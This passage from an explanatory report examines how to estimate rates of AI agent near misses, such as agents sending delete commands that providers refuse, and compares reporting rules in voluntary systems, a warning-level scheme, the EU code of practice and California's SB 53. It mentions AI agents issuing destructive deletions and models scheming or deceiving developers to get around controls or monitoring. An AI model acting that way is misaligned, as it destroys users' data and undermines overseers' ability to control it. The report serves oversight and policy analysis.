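The first two transitions imply that about 15 sessions per million reach a delete command, with an upper limit of 68. After 50 refusals, the chance that the provider carries out a command could still be 7%. Multiplying these two limits, each of which has a 2.5% chance of being too low, gives an upper limit of 4.8 deletions per million sessions. Counting deletions directly gives a tighter limit of 3 per million by the 3/n rule, if the developer is certain that none of the million logged sessions ended in a deletion.

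With 1,000 refusals, the limit on the last transition falls to 0.37% and the limit on the whole probability to 0.25 per million, which is 12 times lower than counting alone can give. These limits hold only if the 1,000 tests come from many different sessions. If they all come from 50 sessions, those 50 might not include a kind of session that makes up 7% of the total and always ends in a deletion. The limit on the whole probability then returns to about 4.8 per million.

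Some analysts replace a zero count with a small number. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count so that they can compare rates on a logarithmic scale. This would give the last transition a probability of about 1% after 50 refusals and about 0.05% after 1,000. Neither case had any events, so these figures depend only on the number of tests and the chosen adjustment. An analyst who makes such an adjustment should say so, and also give the rate for the last level that runs reached, the number of tests from that level and the upper limit.

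### Who has to report near misses

One developer may see only a few near misses of a particular kind, so pooling records from several developers would narrow the intervals around the estimate. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that reports of near misses were usually voluntary and that legal duties to report mostly covered serious harm. The nuclear rules described earlier are stricter than most.

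Voluntary systems can attract many reports if people don't fear punishment. Pilots and other aviation workers in the United States send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA has received more than two million since 1975. When the railway regulator copied this system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines, because they compete more fiercely and already share little about their models. Voluntary reports are better for discovering new kinds of near miss than for measuring rates, since the number of reports depends on how willing people are to send them.

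*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Analysts would watch for seven signs, including scheming, deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and set a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research, and level 3 means several real incidents show a consistent pattern. Measurable harm first appears at level 4, so the scheme is meant to give warning before harm occurs. But analysts can't multiply the chances of passing from one warning level to the next, as they can with the levels used in splitting. The warning level could also rise because more people use agents, even if the risk per session stays the same.

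The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies that sign the code agree to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to review their safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. The code also warns that information about the events before an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident, so companies need to document it in advance.

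However, the code's deadlines for reporting to the authorities apply to serious incidents. A company has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, for example, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, such a report should include patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The authorities would therefore receive these data after a serious incident. Signing the code is also voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

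California's SB 53 is a binding law. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the largest models must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
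- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. It would therefore not require a report when an agent openly sends a delete command and the provider refuses it. Even the deletion at PocketOS would presumably not meet this definition.

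Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the deception clause is the only trigger in SB 53 that works without confirmed harm, and that no binding AI rules make near-miss reporting a general duty. They tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of an AI agent platform in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but the near-miss criterion still triggered an alert. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger at this stage and have the least incentive to disclose it.

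| Proposal or rule | Must anyone report a near miss before harm occurs? |
|---|---|
| Reporting systems that Wei and Heim studied | Usually not; most near-miss reports are voluntary |
| Indications and warning | No; it is a method for monitoring signs |
| EU code of practice | No; companies take near misses into account internally |
| SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |

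Both the EU code and SB 53 also require developers to report some information about risk before any harm occurs. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. Large developers in California assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. Neither the reports nor the summaries have to include a count of near misses.

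SB 53 also doesn't require the information needed to calculate incident rates. The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but it doesn't have to cover how many sessions the developer ran, how many it reviewed or how often the agent had a similar opportunity. From January 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of the reported incidents every year. If the number of incidents doubles from one summary to the next, readers won't be able to tell whether the models became more dangerous, people used them more, or developers searched their logs more carefully.
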